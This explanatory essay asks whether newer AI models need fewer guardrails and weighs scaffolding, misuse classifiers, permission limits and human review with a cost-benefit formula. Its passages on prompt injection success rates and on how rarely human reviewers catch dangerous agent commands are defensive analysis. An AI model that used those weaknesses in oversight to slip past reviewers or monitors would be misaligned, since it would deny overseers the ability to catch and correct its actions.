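# Will the next AI models need fewer guardrails and less supervision? The claim and how to test it

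## What is claimed, by whom, and what "guardrail" can mean

In AI deployment, a guardrail is any measure outside a model's own training that limits or checks what the model does. The model is a program that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI trains on large amounts of text and code to produce text in reply to text. Most products give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user types anything. Many also turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database and letting it act over many steps. Developers have added instructions, filters, access restrictions and approval steps, especially around agents, and people call all of these guardrails.

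Around each major AI model release, practitioners and AI companies tell users that the new model can work with fewer instructions, fewer checks and less human review. Whether they are right depends on which measures they mean, and they do not all mean the same thing by "guardrail".

### The advice before and after a release

In *Claude Mythos Changes Everything. Your AI Stack Isn't Ready*, a 1 April 2026 episode of his daily podcast on AI strategy, Nate B. Jones urged developers to simplify what they had built around weaker models. Claude Mythos was Anthropic's next model, then known to the public mainly through a leak the company had confirmed. In his description of the episode, Jones warns that "3,000-token system prompts are about to become liabilities" (3,000 tokens is a little over 2,000 words) and promises to explain which built-in domain knowledge developers can delete and where "verification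 gates" need to move. Anthropic published its report on the model's abilities and risks, the *System Card* (2026), on 7 April.

*Claude Mythos and the Simplification Imperative* (2026), a written summary of the recording, reports that Jones told developers to go through their prompts line by line and ask whether the model needed each line. He expected 30 to 50 per cent of a typical procedural prompt to become unnecessary once a model became two or three times more capable, a prediction specific enough to check later. As evidence, he described a ten-line research prompt that he had refined over two generations of models, then accidentally replaced with a one-line request that gave a better result. This is weak support for his figures because it comes from one task, and there is no sign that he repeated the comparison.

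Jones wanted to replace human checkpoints during the software process with a single automatic test at the end, because models were now closer to 99 per cent right than to the earlier 85, and because people could no longer read all the code that models produced. Only the first reason is about reliability, and a more accurate model can still produce as many errors if its output grows enough. At 85 per cent, 1,000 changes include 150 faulty ones, the same number as in 15,000 changes at 99 per cent. Without the human checkpoints, fewer people would be looking for those errors.

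In the summaries, Jones proposed removing some things but keeping others, including "guardrails". In the system he recommended, the developer still writes down constraints that must hold however the model reaches its result, such as never disclosing financial data and always verifying that a customer is eligible for a refund. Archivarix's *Claude Mythos Changes Everything. Your AI Stack Isn't Ready*, an AI-generated summary of the same video, also lists the rule about financial data among the guardrails he considered immutable. He left some business rules open to removal, though. *Claude Mythos changes everything your AI stack isn't ready* (2026) quotes him asking listeners which of their business rules they wrote down only because the model could not infer them, and which they could let go.

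Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, gave a developer's version of the advice some weeks earlier, in the start-up investor Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* (February 2026). "We build for the model six months from now," he said, and he recommended that founders do the same. He roughly estimated that scaffolding, by which he meant all the code in a product except the model itself, might raise performance in some domain by 10 or 20 per cent. The next model would then wipe out the gain, he said, so a team could either keep rebuilding the scaffolding or wait.

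Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions that its users write. Cherny also advised anyone whose file had grown too long to delete it, start again and add lines back only when the model went wrong. He thought they would have to add less with each model. This advice is more useful than a prediction alone because users who follow it can see whether the prediction holds. Cherny's own file had two lines, both about getting a colleague to approve his code. The agent was to set each change to merge as soon as somebody accepted it, and to post the change where a teammate would see it. The rest of his instructions were in a shared file of perhaps a couple of thousand tokens, which his team added to several times a week.

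After the release of Claude Fable 5, a later model of the Mythos class, Anthropic put a milder form of the claim into its documentation. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, describes the gains in capability as "a good prompt to re-evaluate which instructions, tools, and guardrails are still needed". Taken literally, this asks developers to check whether they still need them, not to assume that they don't, and the guide also recommends some new instructions. In its own product, however, Anthropic has acted on the stronger reading, that newer models need fewer of them. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models.

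Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, written for users of its agent for general office tasks, makes a version of the claim about supervision. It describes a model that works alone for extended periods and tests its own results as it goes. It also says that the older practices, such as supplying context and writing down repeatable processes, still matter and that the model performs even better with them.

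### Four kinds of guardrail

Anthropic's documentation menu uses the heading "Strengthen guardrails" for advice on both reducing false statements by the model and resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to talk a model out of its restrictions. The software engineer Addy Osmani, writing about Fable 5, complained that guardrails were "real friction", by which he meant the filters that block certain requests. Cherny used the word differently when he interviewed engineers at the finance company Ramp for Anthropic's *Office Hours*. He asked how they made sure that agents had the right guardrails, then talked about which data an agent can reach, what it costs and how good its code is.

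To separate these, suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its database of customer accounts and payments, and an engineer asks the agent to find out why the billing program charged some customers twice.

**Compensating scaffolding** is the instructions, tools and steps around a model that exist only to make up for its weaknesses. For example, the company's system prompt might tell the agent to list a table's columns before querying it and never to guess column names. Somebody presumably added that line after an earlier model had guessed. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compared such prompts to warning signs, each of which suggests that somebody once did something foolish. If the new model looks up the columns without being told, the line is no longer needed.

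Many other lines in a system prompt supply information that a model couldn't work out just by being more capable. For example, a passage in the Claude Opus 5 prompt, reproduced by Willison (2026), states that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. Those events came after the end of the model's training data, so a more capable model with the same data would know no more about them. Similarly, an agent may be able to guess a sensible refund policy, but the company wants it to follow the company's own.

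**Misuse safeguards** stop people from using a model for harm. They are usually classifiers, separate programs that label a request, answer or action as allowed or not. If someone asks the agent to write a tool for breaking into a competitor's database, a classifier should block the request. Making the model more competent doesn't reduce this risk, since a better model would write a better tool. Classifiers can also block harmless requests, which is called a false positive. For example, an engineer may be refused after asking whether an attacker could reach the payment records through the website's search box. Anthropic warns in its guide that harmless security work can trigger Fable 5's classifiers.

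Developers can loosen a misuse safeguard without changing the model. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports that Cherny conceded the classifiers were "trigger-happy" and said Anthropic was working on them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. Users met fewer obstacles because the classifier had become more exact, while the underlying risk stayed the same.

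**Permission limits** are technical restrictions on what an agent can reach or change, whatever it decides to do. In the example, the company can give the agent a read-only key to the database. The agent can then study the double charges but cannot delete a payment record, whether it tries to because it misunderstood its task or because an outsider hid an instruction in a customer's message. The key does not stop the agent from reading private records and passing them on, so the company would also need to limit where the agent can send data.

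A sentence in the system prompt that forbids deletion works only as long as the model follows it, though it may look like the same protection. Likewise, "Never disclose financial data", one of the rules Jones wanted to keep, is an instruction when it is written in a prompt. It becomes a permission limit when the agent has no access to the data.

**Human review** means that a person approves an agent's actions beforehand or checks the results afterwards. For example, the engineer reads the proposed repair to the billing program and accepts or rejects it. This category also covers monitoring, in which a person or another model watches the agent's actions or written reasoning while it works. Cherny gave Y Combinator an example of monitoring that shrank as models improved. Claude Code used to show the name of every file it read, but Anthropic replaced the names with a count. He said the change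 would have been premature six months earlier, because the model still read the wrong files too often. Some users objected to the change, and Anthropic added a setting that restores the details.

Now the company replaces its model with a stronger one. An engineer tries the new model without the line about column names, finds that its queries are correct, and reports that it needs fewer guardrails. The engineer is right about that line, but the test doesn't justify a manager who hears the report and replaces the read-only key with one that has full rights. An agent that writes correct queries can also write a correct command to delete the table.

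Ramp's engineers described much the same division. Rahul Sengottuvelu, the company's chief technology officer, said they kept removing scaffolding because each model outgrew it. When Cherny asked whether they gave agents a read-only key to their data systems, he agreed, and his colleague Austin Ray spoke of "good old fashioned hard controls" and of least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access it needs. Sengottuvelu added that the layers of defence allowed Ramp to move faster and give agents more access. By his account, the permission limits are part of why the company can drop other things. Ramp is only one company, and its engineers were speaking on its supplier's website, but restrictions are unlikely to be exaggerated in a customer story meant to sell an agent.

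### What the speakers stand to gain

Jones makes his living from an audience. His episode description asks listeners to subscribe and sends them to his newsletter for "playbooks", and a warning that their systems will soon be out of date gives them a reason to go there. He spoke before the model was released, so hardly any of his listeners could try his advice on it at the time.

Anthropic's interest is larger and more direct. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Claude Code is built* reports that Claude Code, which Cherny runs, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year within about three months of its general release in May 2025. Cherny is also a convinced user. He told a conference in June that he had not written code by hand for about eight months, according to *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic charges developers by the token,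 and an agent that works for hours without waiting for approval uses more tokens than one that keeps stopping. The page with the Ramp interview has a "Contact sales" button, and the guests say there that they set no limit on what each employee spends on tokens. Advice to shorten system prompts goes slightly against Anthropic's interest, since customers pay for those tokens too.

*Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, by the writer Cal Newport, concludes that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies claim until someone can verify it independently, which is too strict as a general rule. Cherny's team has repeatedly rewritten its own product based on his view, so it has a lot to lose if he is wrong, and Anthropic can observe how its models behave in far more settings than any customer can. A commercial motive doesn't make a claim false, but it does make repetition a poor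 guide, because people who profit from a claim will keep repeating it whether or not they have tested it. Cherny openly acknowledged misjudging one such question. A year earlier, he would have expected the plain text window in which Claude Code runs to last about three months, but it was still in use.

A model developer's interest in a claim matters more when customers can't check the claim themselves. A customer can delete ten lines from a system prompt and rerun last week's tasks in an afternoon, so it hardly matters who recommended the change or why. Customers have no comparable way to find out how many attackers a classifier has blocked, so they must rely far more on the model developer's word.

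## The argument from better models to fewer safeguards, premise by premise

People who expect new models to need fewer guardrails seldom set out their reasoning in full. Most of it fits into five steps:

1. A safeguard exists because the model makes a certain error.
2. The next model makes that error less often.
3. The stakes and the use of the model stay the same.
4. The safeguard costs money, time or usefulness.
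5. So the safeguard should go.

*Get Out of the Model's Way* (2026), a post by PromptLayer, which sells tools for managing prompts, covers every step except the third. It describes a database agent at the software company Vercel. The agent's builders expected the model to get lost in complicated tables and make up table names, so they "built guardrails for every turn". They later deleted most of the agent's tools and reported that it became faster and more accurate.

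Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow yet. The model would make fewer errors, but the safeguard would still catch some of them. Whether to remove the safeguard depends on how the harm from the remaining errors compares with the burden of keeping it.

### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

For a single action, the comparison is short. Keep the safeguard if

p × d × L > c

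where p is the probability that the model makes the error, d the share of those errors that the safeguard catches, L the average loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of the safeguard per action. The cost includes lost usefulness, such as delays and harmless actions that the safeguard blocks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate risk in a similar way, as the probability that an agent breaks a rule times the expected severity when it does. The factor d is needed here because a safeguard deserves credit only for the errors it stops.

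Suppose the company with the billing problem lets an agent correct customers' accounts, and a clerk checks each correction before it takes effect. The agent gets 1 correction in 1,000 wrong, the clerk catches 80 per cent of these errors, and each error that gets through costs the company $500. The clerk's check is worth 1/1,000 × 0.8 × $500 = $0.40 per correction. If the check takes 18 seconds at $60 an hour, it costs $0.30, so the company should keep it.

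A new model gets only 1 correction in 5,000 wrong. The check is now worth $0.08, so the company should drop it. But if the company also lets the new model correct its business customers' accounts, where a mistake costs $2,500, the check on those corrections is worth $0.40 again. The company should keep that check, even though the model is just as good at these corrections as at the others.

A team can also work out in advance how good a model would have to be before a check can be removed. The check on ordinary accounts costs more than it saves when the error rate falls below c ÷ (d × L), which is about 1 in 1,330 here. In *The Two-Speed Roadmap*, Pan advises teams to write down such a removal trigger when they build a workaround. His example is a parser, a program that extracts data from a model's reply, which the team should delete once a model produces correctly structured output more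 than 99 per cent of the time. The right threshold depends on the loss, so 99 per cent may be enough if a failed reply only means asking again, but far too low if it sends a payment to the wrong person.

The rule uses averages, so it works poorly when losses are rare and very large. If an error happens once in 100 million actions and costs $50 million, a check that catches 80 per cent of cases is also worth $0.40 per action. A company can absorb many $500 mistakes, but the $50 million one might end it. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. A company should do the same with losses it could not survive, however small their expected value.

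### Which guardrails correct the model's errors

Compensating scaffolding fits the first premise by definition. Pan calls such work "depreciating" because it loses value as models improve. He contrasts it with a company's own data, connections to other systems and tests of what counts as a correct answer, all of which a better model can make more use of.

The premise applies only partly to human review and permission limits. The clerk catches the agent's mistakes but may also notice that the customer's complaint was about something else, or that the company's policy produces an absurd result. The read-only key prevents accidental deletions, which better models may make less often. It also prevents deletions triggered by an outsider's hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection.

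Prompt injection is a harder case because success depends on both the model and the attacker. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic, which published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). With no additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So models can become better at ignoring planted instructions. However, Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A real attacker would look for whatever works on a company's current agent, and a low error rate against old attacks is weak evidence of how long that would take.

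Misuse safeguards don't fit the premise, because a model that writes a good break-in tool on request has made no error in its task. If we apply the formula anyway, p becomes the share of requests that come from people who mean harm, which depends on who uses the product. L depends on how much the answer helps those people, so it grows with the model's ability. If the same users can do twice as much damage with a new model's answers, the classifier that blocks those answers prevents twice as much damage as before.

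Developers can train a model to recognise and refuse harmful requests, and a model that does this more reliably leaves less for the classifier to catch. But the developer has to measure that improvement separately, because a higher score in programming or mathematics is no evidence of it.

### What the bitter lesson supports

Practitioners often support the premise that the next model will make fewer errors by citing *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay about the history of AI research. Sutton argues that general methods that can use ever more computing power have outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so the general methods keep improving, while the built-in knowledge stays the same.

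Sutton's examples come from 70 years of research. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term but eventually stops producing gains and can hold back progress.

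A developer who writes a system prompt with twelve steps for investigating a double charge is building in human knowledge of how to do the task, much as the chess researchers did. Andrew Qu, who built Vercel's agent, said its improvement after he removed the tools was another example of the bitter lesson.

But Sutton was writing about how researchers should build AI systems, and his evidence covers decades. He gives no reason to think that any particular error will become rarer in the next release. A company choosing a prompt for the next three months could even cite him to justify keeping the twelve steps, since he says such knowledge helps in the short term.

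His argument is also about how well a system performs its task, and he doesn't mention permissions or review. A read-only key limits the damage if an agent's investigation of a double charge goes wrong, without dictating how the agent investigates. The 1997 chess program won without much human strategy, but its win doesn't show what data a system should be allowed to access. PromptLayer itself mentions open-source tools that let developers run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where its commands can't affect other systems, and recommends regression checks and monitoring when a team changes models. It also thinks constraints make sense for work with a fixed structure, such as a report that must follow a template.

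One test of whether errors have become rarer comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and introduced faults into the tools. Their overall reliability score combines how consistently an agent behaves, how well it handles such changes and how accurately it judges its own chances of success. Over 24 months, this score rose only a little, and considerably less than accuracy. It improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

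In the customer service tasks, however, the newest models committed markedly fewer violations, such as changing a booking without authorisation or failing to verify a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations. This is encouraging for the second premise, but there were only 26 tasks, another language model judged the violations, and the researchers did not test deliberate attacks. A company also can't take a single error rate from these results to put into the formula. With a new model, it might be justified in dropping the check on customers' identity while the check on refund amounts still pays for itself.

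### More use and higher stakes

Use of AI agents has grown. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how much independence people give the company's agents, reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

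Suppose our billing company used to make 100,000 corrections a month, 100 of them wrong. It installs the better model, which cuts the error rate fivefold to 1 in 5,000, and then uses it for ten times as many corrections. The company now makes a million corrections a month, 200 of them wrong. Without any safeguard, the monthly loss at $500 per error has doubled from $50,000 to $100,000.

The clerk's check still isn't worth keeping. Checking a million corrections at $0.30 each would cost $300,000 and prevent $80,000 of losses. Growth in use raises the cost of a per-action check in the same proportion as its benefit, so it can't change the decision. The result is different for a safeguard whose cost is fixed. Suppose an automatic limit on what the agent can change also catches 80 per cent of the errors and costs $10,000 a month to maintain, regardless of how many corrections pass through it:

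| Model and monthly use | Errors | Losses the limit prevents | Decision at $10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 100,000 corrections | 100 | $40,000 | Keep |
| New model, 100,000 corrections | 20 | $8,000 | Drop |
| New model, 1,000,000 corrections | 200 | $80,000 | Keep |

Many permission limits take roughly the same amount of work however much the agent does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. That work doesn't grow with each command, so a sandbox becomes more worthwhile as the agent runs more of them.

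People also change how they use an agent as they come to trust it. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of them, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They didn't jump when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, which suggests many of them were still watching.

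Psychologists and economists have long studied a similar response to safety measures, called risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety standards had had no overall effect, because drivers used the added safety to drive more aggressively. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention that urges researchers to move on from the concept, describes his results as "since proven to be erroneous".

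Some later experiments have found the behaviour itself. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet wearers took more risks in laboratory tests, although the helmet couldn't protect them from anything there. Research on actual cycling is less consistent. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with them.

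In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) tested whether such behaviour cancels the protection. They sent experimenters to ask pedestrians for directions in the streets of Paris during the COVID-19 pandemic. In more than 4,500 interactions, pedestrians stood an estimated 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. The researchers then calculated an extreme case, with a much larger change in distance and a mask that only halved the risk of infection. Even in that case, the mask's protection outweighed the added risk from standing closer.

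Hedlund's 2000 review, summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), concluded that compensation occurs in some settings but not others. It depends on whether people notice the safety measure, how effective they think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. All four factors seem to favour compensation with AI agents, because companies publicise new models heavily, users expect them to be better, handing over more work saves time, and users can often choose the permissions themselves.

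If people compensated for a better model only partly, as they did with masks, that would weaken the argument for removing a safeguard but not defeat it. In the billing example, the loss per error has to rise fivefold to cancel the fivefold fall in errors. If the loss only doubles, to $1,000, the clerk's check is worth $0.16, which is less than it costs.

But masks may be a poor guide to the size of the effect. Few pedestrians wear a mask so that they can stand closer to strangers, whereas companies often buy a better model so that they can give it work they didn't trust the old one with. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper on whether safety measures can make AI more dangerous, has a closer comparison. Chalk improves a climber's grip, so she gets higher before she falls, and the fall is worse. The paper compares chalk to safety measures, but the comparison applies equally well to a more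 reliable model. It assumes that the climber eventually falls, though, and if the chalk gets her safely to the top, she was right to use it.

### What a check costs and how much it catches

Safeguards do have drawbacks, as the fourth premise states, and an especially visible one is that approval prompts interrupt people all day. Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user, and made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. The company reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes. Those customers chose to adopt it, so they may already have differed from the others.

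The same announcement contains rare measurements of d. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

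These figures come from a company that was promoting the classifier, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own files may do better. Still, the difference is large enough to matter. If the clerk in the billing example caught 13.6 per cent of errors instead of 80, the check would have been worth about $0.07 per correction even with the old model, and the clerk's employer should have dropped or redesigned it before the new model arrived. A classifier that catches 89 per cent and costs one cent per action, including the cost of blocking harmless actions, would still be worth keeping with the new model, at about $0.09.

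A company can be right to remove a human check for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. It can also respond to a better model by making a safeguard cheaper instead of removing it.

The share of errors that people catch may fall as the model improves. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment in which people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. If a similar effect reduced the clerk's catch rate from 80 to 60 per cent, the check on business accounts would be worth exactly the $0.30 it costs. A very reliable agent's errors are far rarer than the targets in this experiment, so the size of the effect on its reviewer is a guess.

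It also depends on what reviewers learn about their own decisions. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies in which the effect appeared only when people were told whether they had been right, presumably because this taught them how rare the targets were. Other studies raised detection by adding short periods with many targets and immediate feedback. A company that wants to keep its clerk attentive could try the same with planted errors, which would also let it measure d.

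Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers use. The model and the classifier are the same as in routine work, but a mistake can do far more damage.

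## Instructions and scaffolding that make up for a weaker model

Scaffolding that makes up for a model's weaknesses is the easiest kind of guardrail to test. Developers can remove one part, run the same tasks on a new model and see whether the error it was meant to prevent comes back. Anthropic has done this with its own agents, and outside researchers have run similar experiments on other agents.

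### Anthropic's harness for long programming jobs

In March 2026, Anthropic published a study of a harness, or scaffolding, for programming jobs that take hours. Its author, Rajasekaran, wanted Claude to build complete applications from a short request without human help, and changed the harness as new models came out.

An earlier harness ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. As code and tool results gradually filled that window during a long job, Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up before the work was finished. Summarising the earlier part of the session, a technique called compaction, didn't solve the problem, so the harness used context resets. It started a new agent with an empty window and gave it a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. The resets kept the work going but made the harness slower and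 more complicated, and they used more tokens.

Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so Rajasekaran removed the resets and let a single session run the whole job, with compaction. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide for developers, calls the old resets "dead weight". It also gives each model's score with compaction on BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for answers. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43 per cent however large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 reached 68 per cent and Opus 4.6 reached 84. But Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, so a company that uses Sonnet can't assume from these figures that its next model will improve as much.

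The new harness divided the work among three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then wrote the code in sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and sent the work back if it fell below a fixed standard on any criterion.

Rajasekaran asked this harness and a single agent, both running on Opus 4.5, for a program that lets people make retro video games. The harness cost over 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game, although one wall was too high to jump over. This was only one request, and the person who judged the results had designed the harness, though there is little room for opinion about whether a character responds to the controls.

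Rajasekaran then tried to make the harness cheaper. The first attempt cut it back radically and added some new ideas at the same time. It didn't match the original's performance, and it left Rajasekaran unsure which parts had mattered. After that, Rajasekaran removed one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while this work was going on, and the parts fared differently:

| Part | Weakness it made up for | What happened to it |
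|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 ended long jobs early | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Opus 4.5 needed the work in small pieces to stay coherent | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | The generator builds too little from a short request | Kept with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | The generator misses faults and overrates its own work | Kept with Opus 4.6, but moved from every sprint to the end of the build |

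The evaluator was now an unnecessary expense on work that Opus 4.6 did reliably alone, but it still found faults in harder work. In one test, the simplified harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours without sprints. The evaluator then found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in a later round, that the record button didn't record anything.

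The study doesn't describe a run of the same harness on Opus 4.5 without sprints. Rajasekaran believed that Opus 4.5 had needed them, but they may already have been unnecessary. This doesn't matter to a developer deciding whether to keep sprints with Opus 4.6, but it weakens the study as evidence that the next model will need less scaffolding. If Opus 4.5 didn't need sprints either, dropping them for Opus 4.6 doesn't show that the model improved.

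Rajasekaran concluded that the range of useful harnesses changes as models improve but doesn't shrink. A better model makes some parts unnecessary, but it can also take on harder jobs, where new parts can help. For example, Rajasekaran added instructions on how to build AI agents into the applications, a subject too recent for Claude's training data to cover well. A company that keeps giving its agents harder work could end up with as much scaffolding as it has today, even if it eventually deletes every current part.

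### What other researchers found when they removed parts

An ablation removes a component and measures what changes. *Trace-to-Architecture*, a study of how to revise a harness by diagnosing its failures, shows most directly what compensating scaffolding does. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) tested an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 241 tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science experiments. The researchers defined the error that each component was meant to prevent before they removed anything, then counted the tasks in which it occurred:

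| Component | Tasks with the error, component in place | Tasks with the error, component removed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that block invalid or repeatedly useless actions | 0 | 30 |
| Library of skill cards | 4 | 28 |
| Memory of earlier observations | 14 | 48 |

The researchers ran each reduced version only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. This model still needed all three components. When a team changes models, repeating the same count would be more informative than watching the overall score.

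*YouRA* (2026) tested an agent that carries out research projects, using Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 on ten tasks each. The quality of the work fell significantly when any one of four components was removed: the agent's tools, a step in which it reflects on failures and redesigns its approach, a lasting record of its progress, and a separate controller. The sample was too small to rank the components. Because the comparison pools the three models, it can't show whether the newest model needed any component less.

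The instructions in a harness seem to matter less than its scripts and skills. *Harness^2* (2026) improved a harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash and raised its average score on programming, web and office tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the prompt-related parts lowered the score to 79.3, removing the scripts lowered it to 77.1, and removing the skills (guides to particular kinds of work) lowered it to 75.5. On the office tasks, the prompt-related parts added only 0.3 points, while the scripts added 7.4. If other harnesses are similar, a developer who wants to simplify one should start with the prompt.

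The total improvement is about 12 per cent, within Cherny's rough estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. He also claims that the gain will disappear with the next model, and testing that would require running both versions of the harness on that model too.

Three other studies do compare models of different strength. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the advantage of dividing a task among several agents, rather than giving it to one, diminished as models improved. This fits Rajasekaran's experience with sprints. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolding for weaker ones in 72 runs. The best scaffold raised a weaker model's score from 0.489 to 0.912, but stronger models had less to gain. Developers also had to apply scaffolding more selectively with stronger models, because it could spoil answers the model would have got right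 alone.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports a different result on the harm from surplus scaffolding. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five common components (planning, tools, memory, self-reflection and document retrieval) on two sets of questions, one requiring facts from several documents and one consisting of school mathematics. In every setting, some smaller combination did at least as well as all five together. The best smaller combination's lead over the full set was 32 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 19 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter Llama and roughly zero with Claude Haiku 4.5.

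So the extra components did the most harm to the weakest model. This goes against the common warning that old scaffolding holds better models back. For a developer using Haiku 4.5 on such questions, removing components would save money but wouldn't improve the answers. But Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line, and short questions are very different from a programming job that lasts hours. Picking the best of 31 smaller combinations after seeing the results also favours them, because some will do well by luck.

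Liu also found signs that tools, self-reflection and retrieval helped more together than their separate effects would suggest, though the estimate was very uncertain. If components interact like this, removing them one at a time can give the wrong impression of what each contributes.

In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared whole scaffolds instead of components. It tested the commercial coding agents against its own, more general scaffolds. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Opus 4.5 was tested in both Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. Claude Code has much longer instructions, to-do lists and the option of starting further agents.

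METR recalculated the results on many random resamples. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7 per cent of them, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, beat it in only 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's researcher suspected that the checklist was part of the reason. But Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who check in on the work, and nobody did so in METR's tests.

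METR and Rajasekaran both used Opus 4.5, but only Rajasekaran found that elaborate scaffolding helped. The evaluator and the task probably explain the difference. Claude Code's to-do lists help a model organise its work, whereas Rajasekaran's evaluator tested the finished application and reported its faults back. METR's tasks were also scored automatically, so somebody had already decided what counted as success. Rajasekaran's one-sentence request left far more for a planner to add.

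### The cut to Claude Code's system prompt

Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by over 80 per cent in July 2026 and gave an example of the changes. It had previously told the agent to write no comments (notes for people who read the code later) by default, and never more than one short line. It now asks the agent to write code that resembles the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

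The old rule was wrong for users who wanted more comments and for unusually complex code. Anthropic had accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule. It now thinks newer models can judge for themselves. The rules had also begun to conflict. In transcripts of its own staff's sessions, Anthropic found single requests that contained both an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and one not to add comments. The instructions came from the system prompt, the skills and the user, and Claude had to work out which to follow.

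Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Claude Code, gave Willison more detail about the cut in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). Wu said some instructions were right about 90 per cent of the time and misleading otherwise. For example, the old prompt told Claude to always verify changes to a program's user interface, which is excessive when someone only wants a word corrected. The team now explains why larger changes need to be checked in the running program.

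Wu also said that only the most advanced models get the short prompt, while older ones keep the full version. This is some evidence that the deleted lines made up for weaknesses. If they had been bad instructions, Anthropic would have had good reason to delete them for every model. Shihipar said that Opus 4.8 gets the short prompt too, so the change didn't depend on Fable 5 alone.

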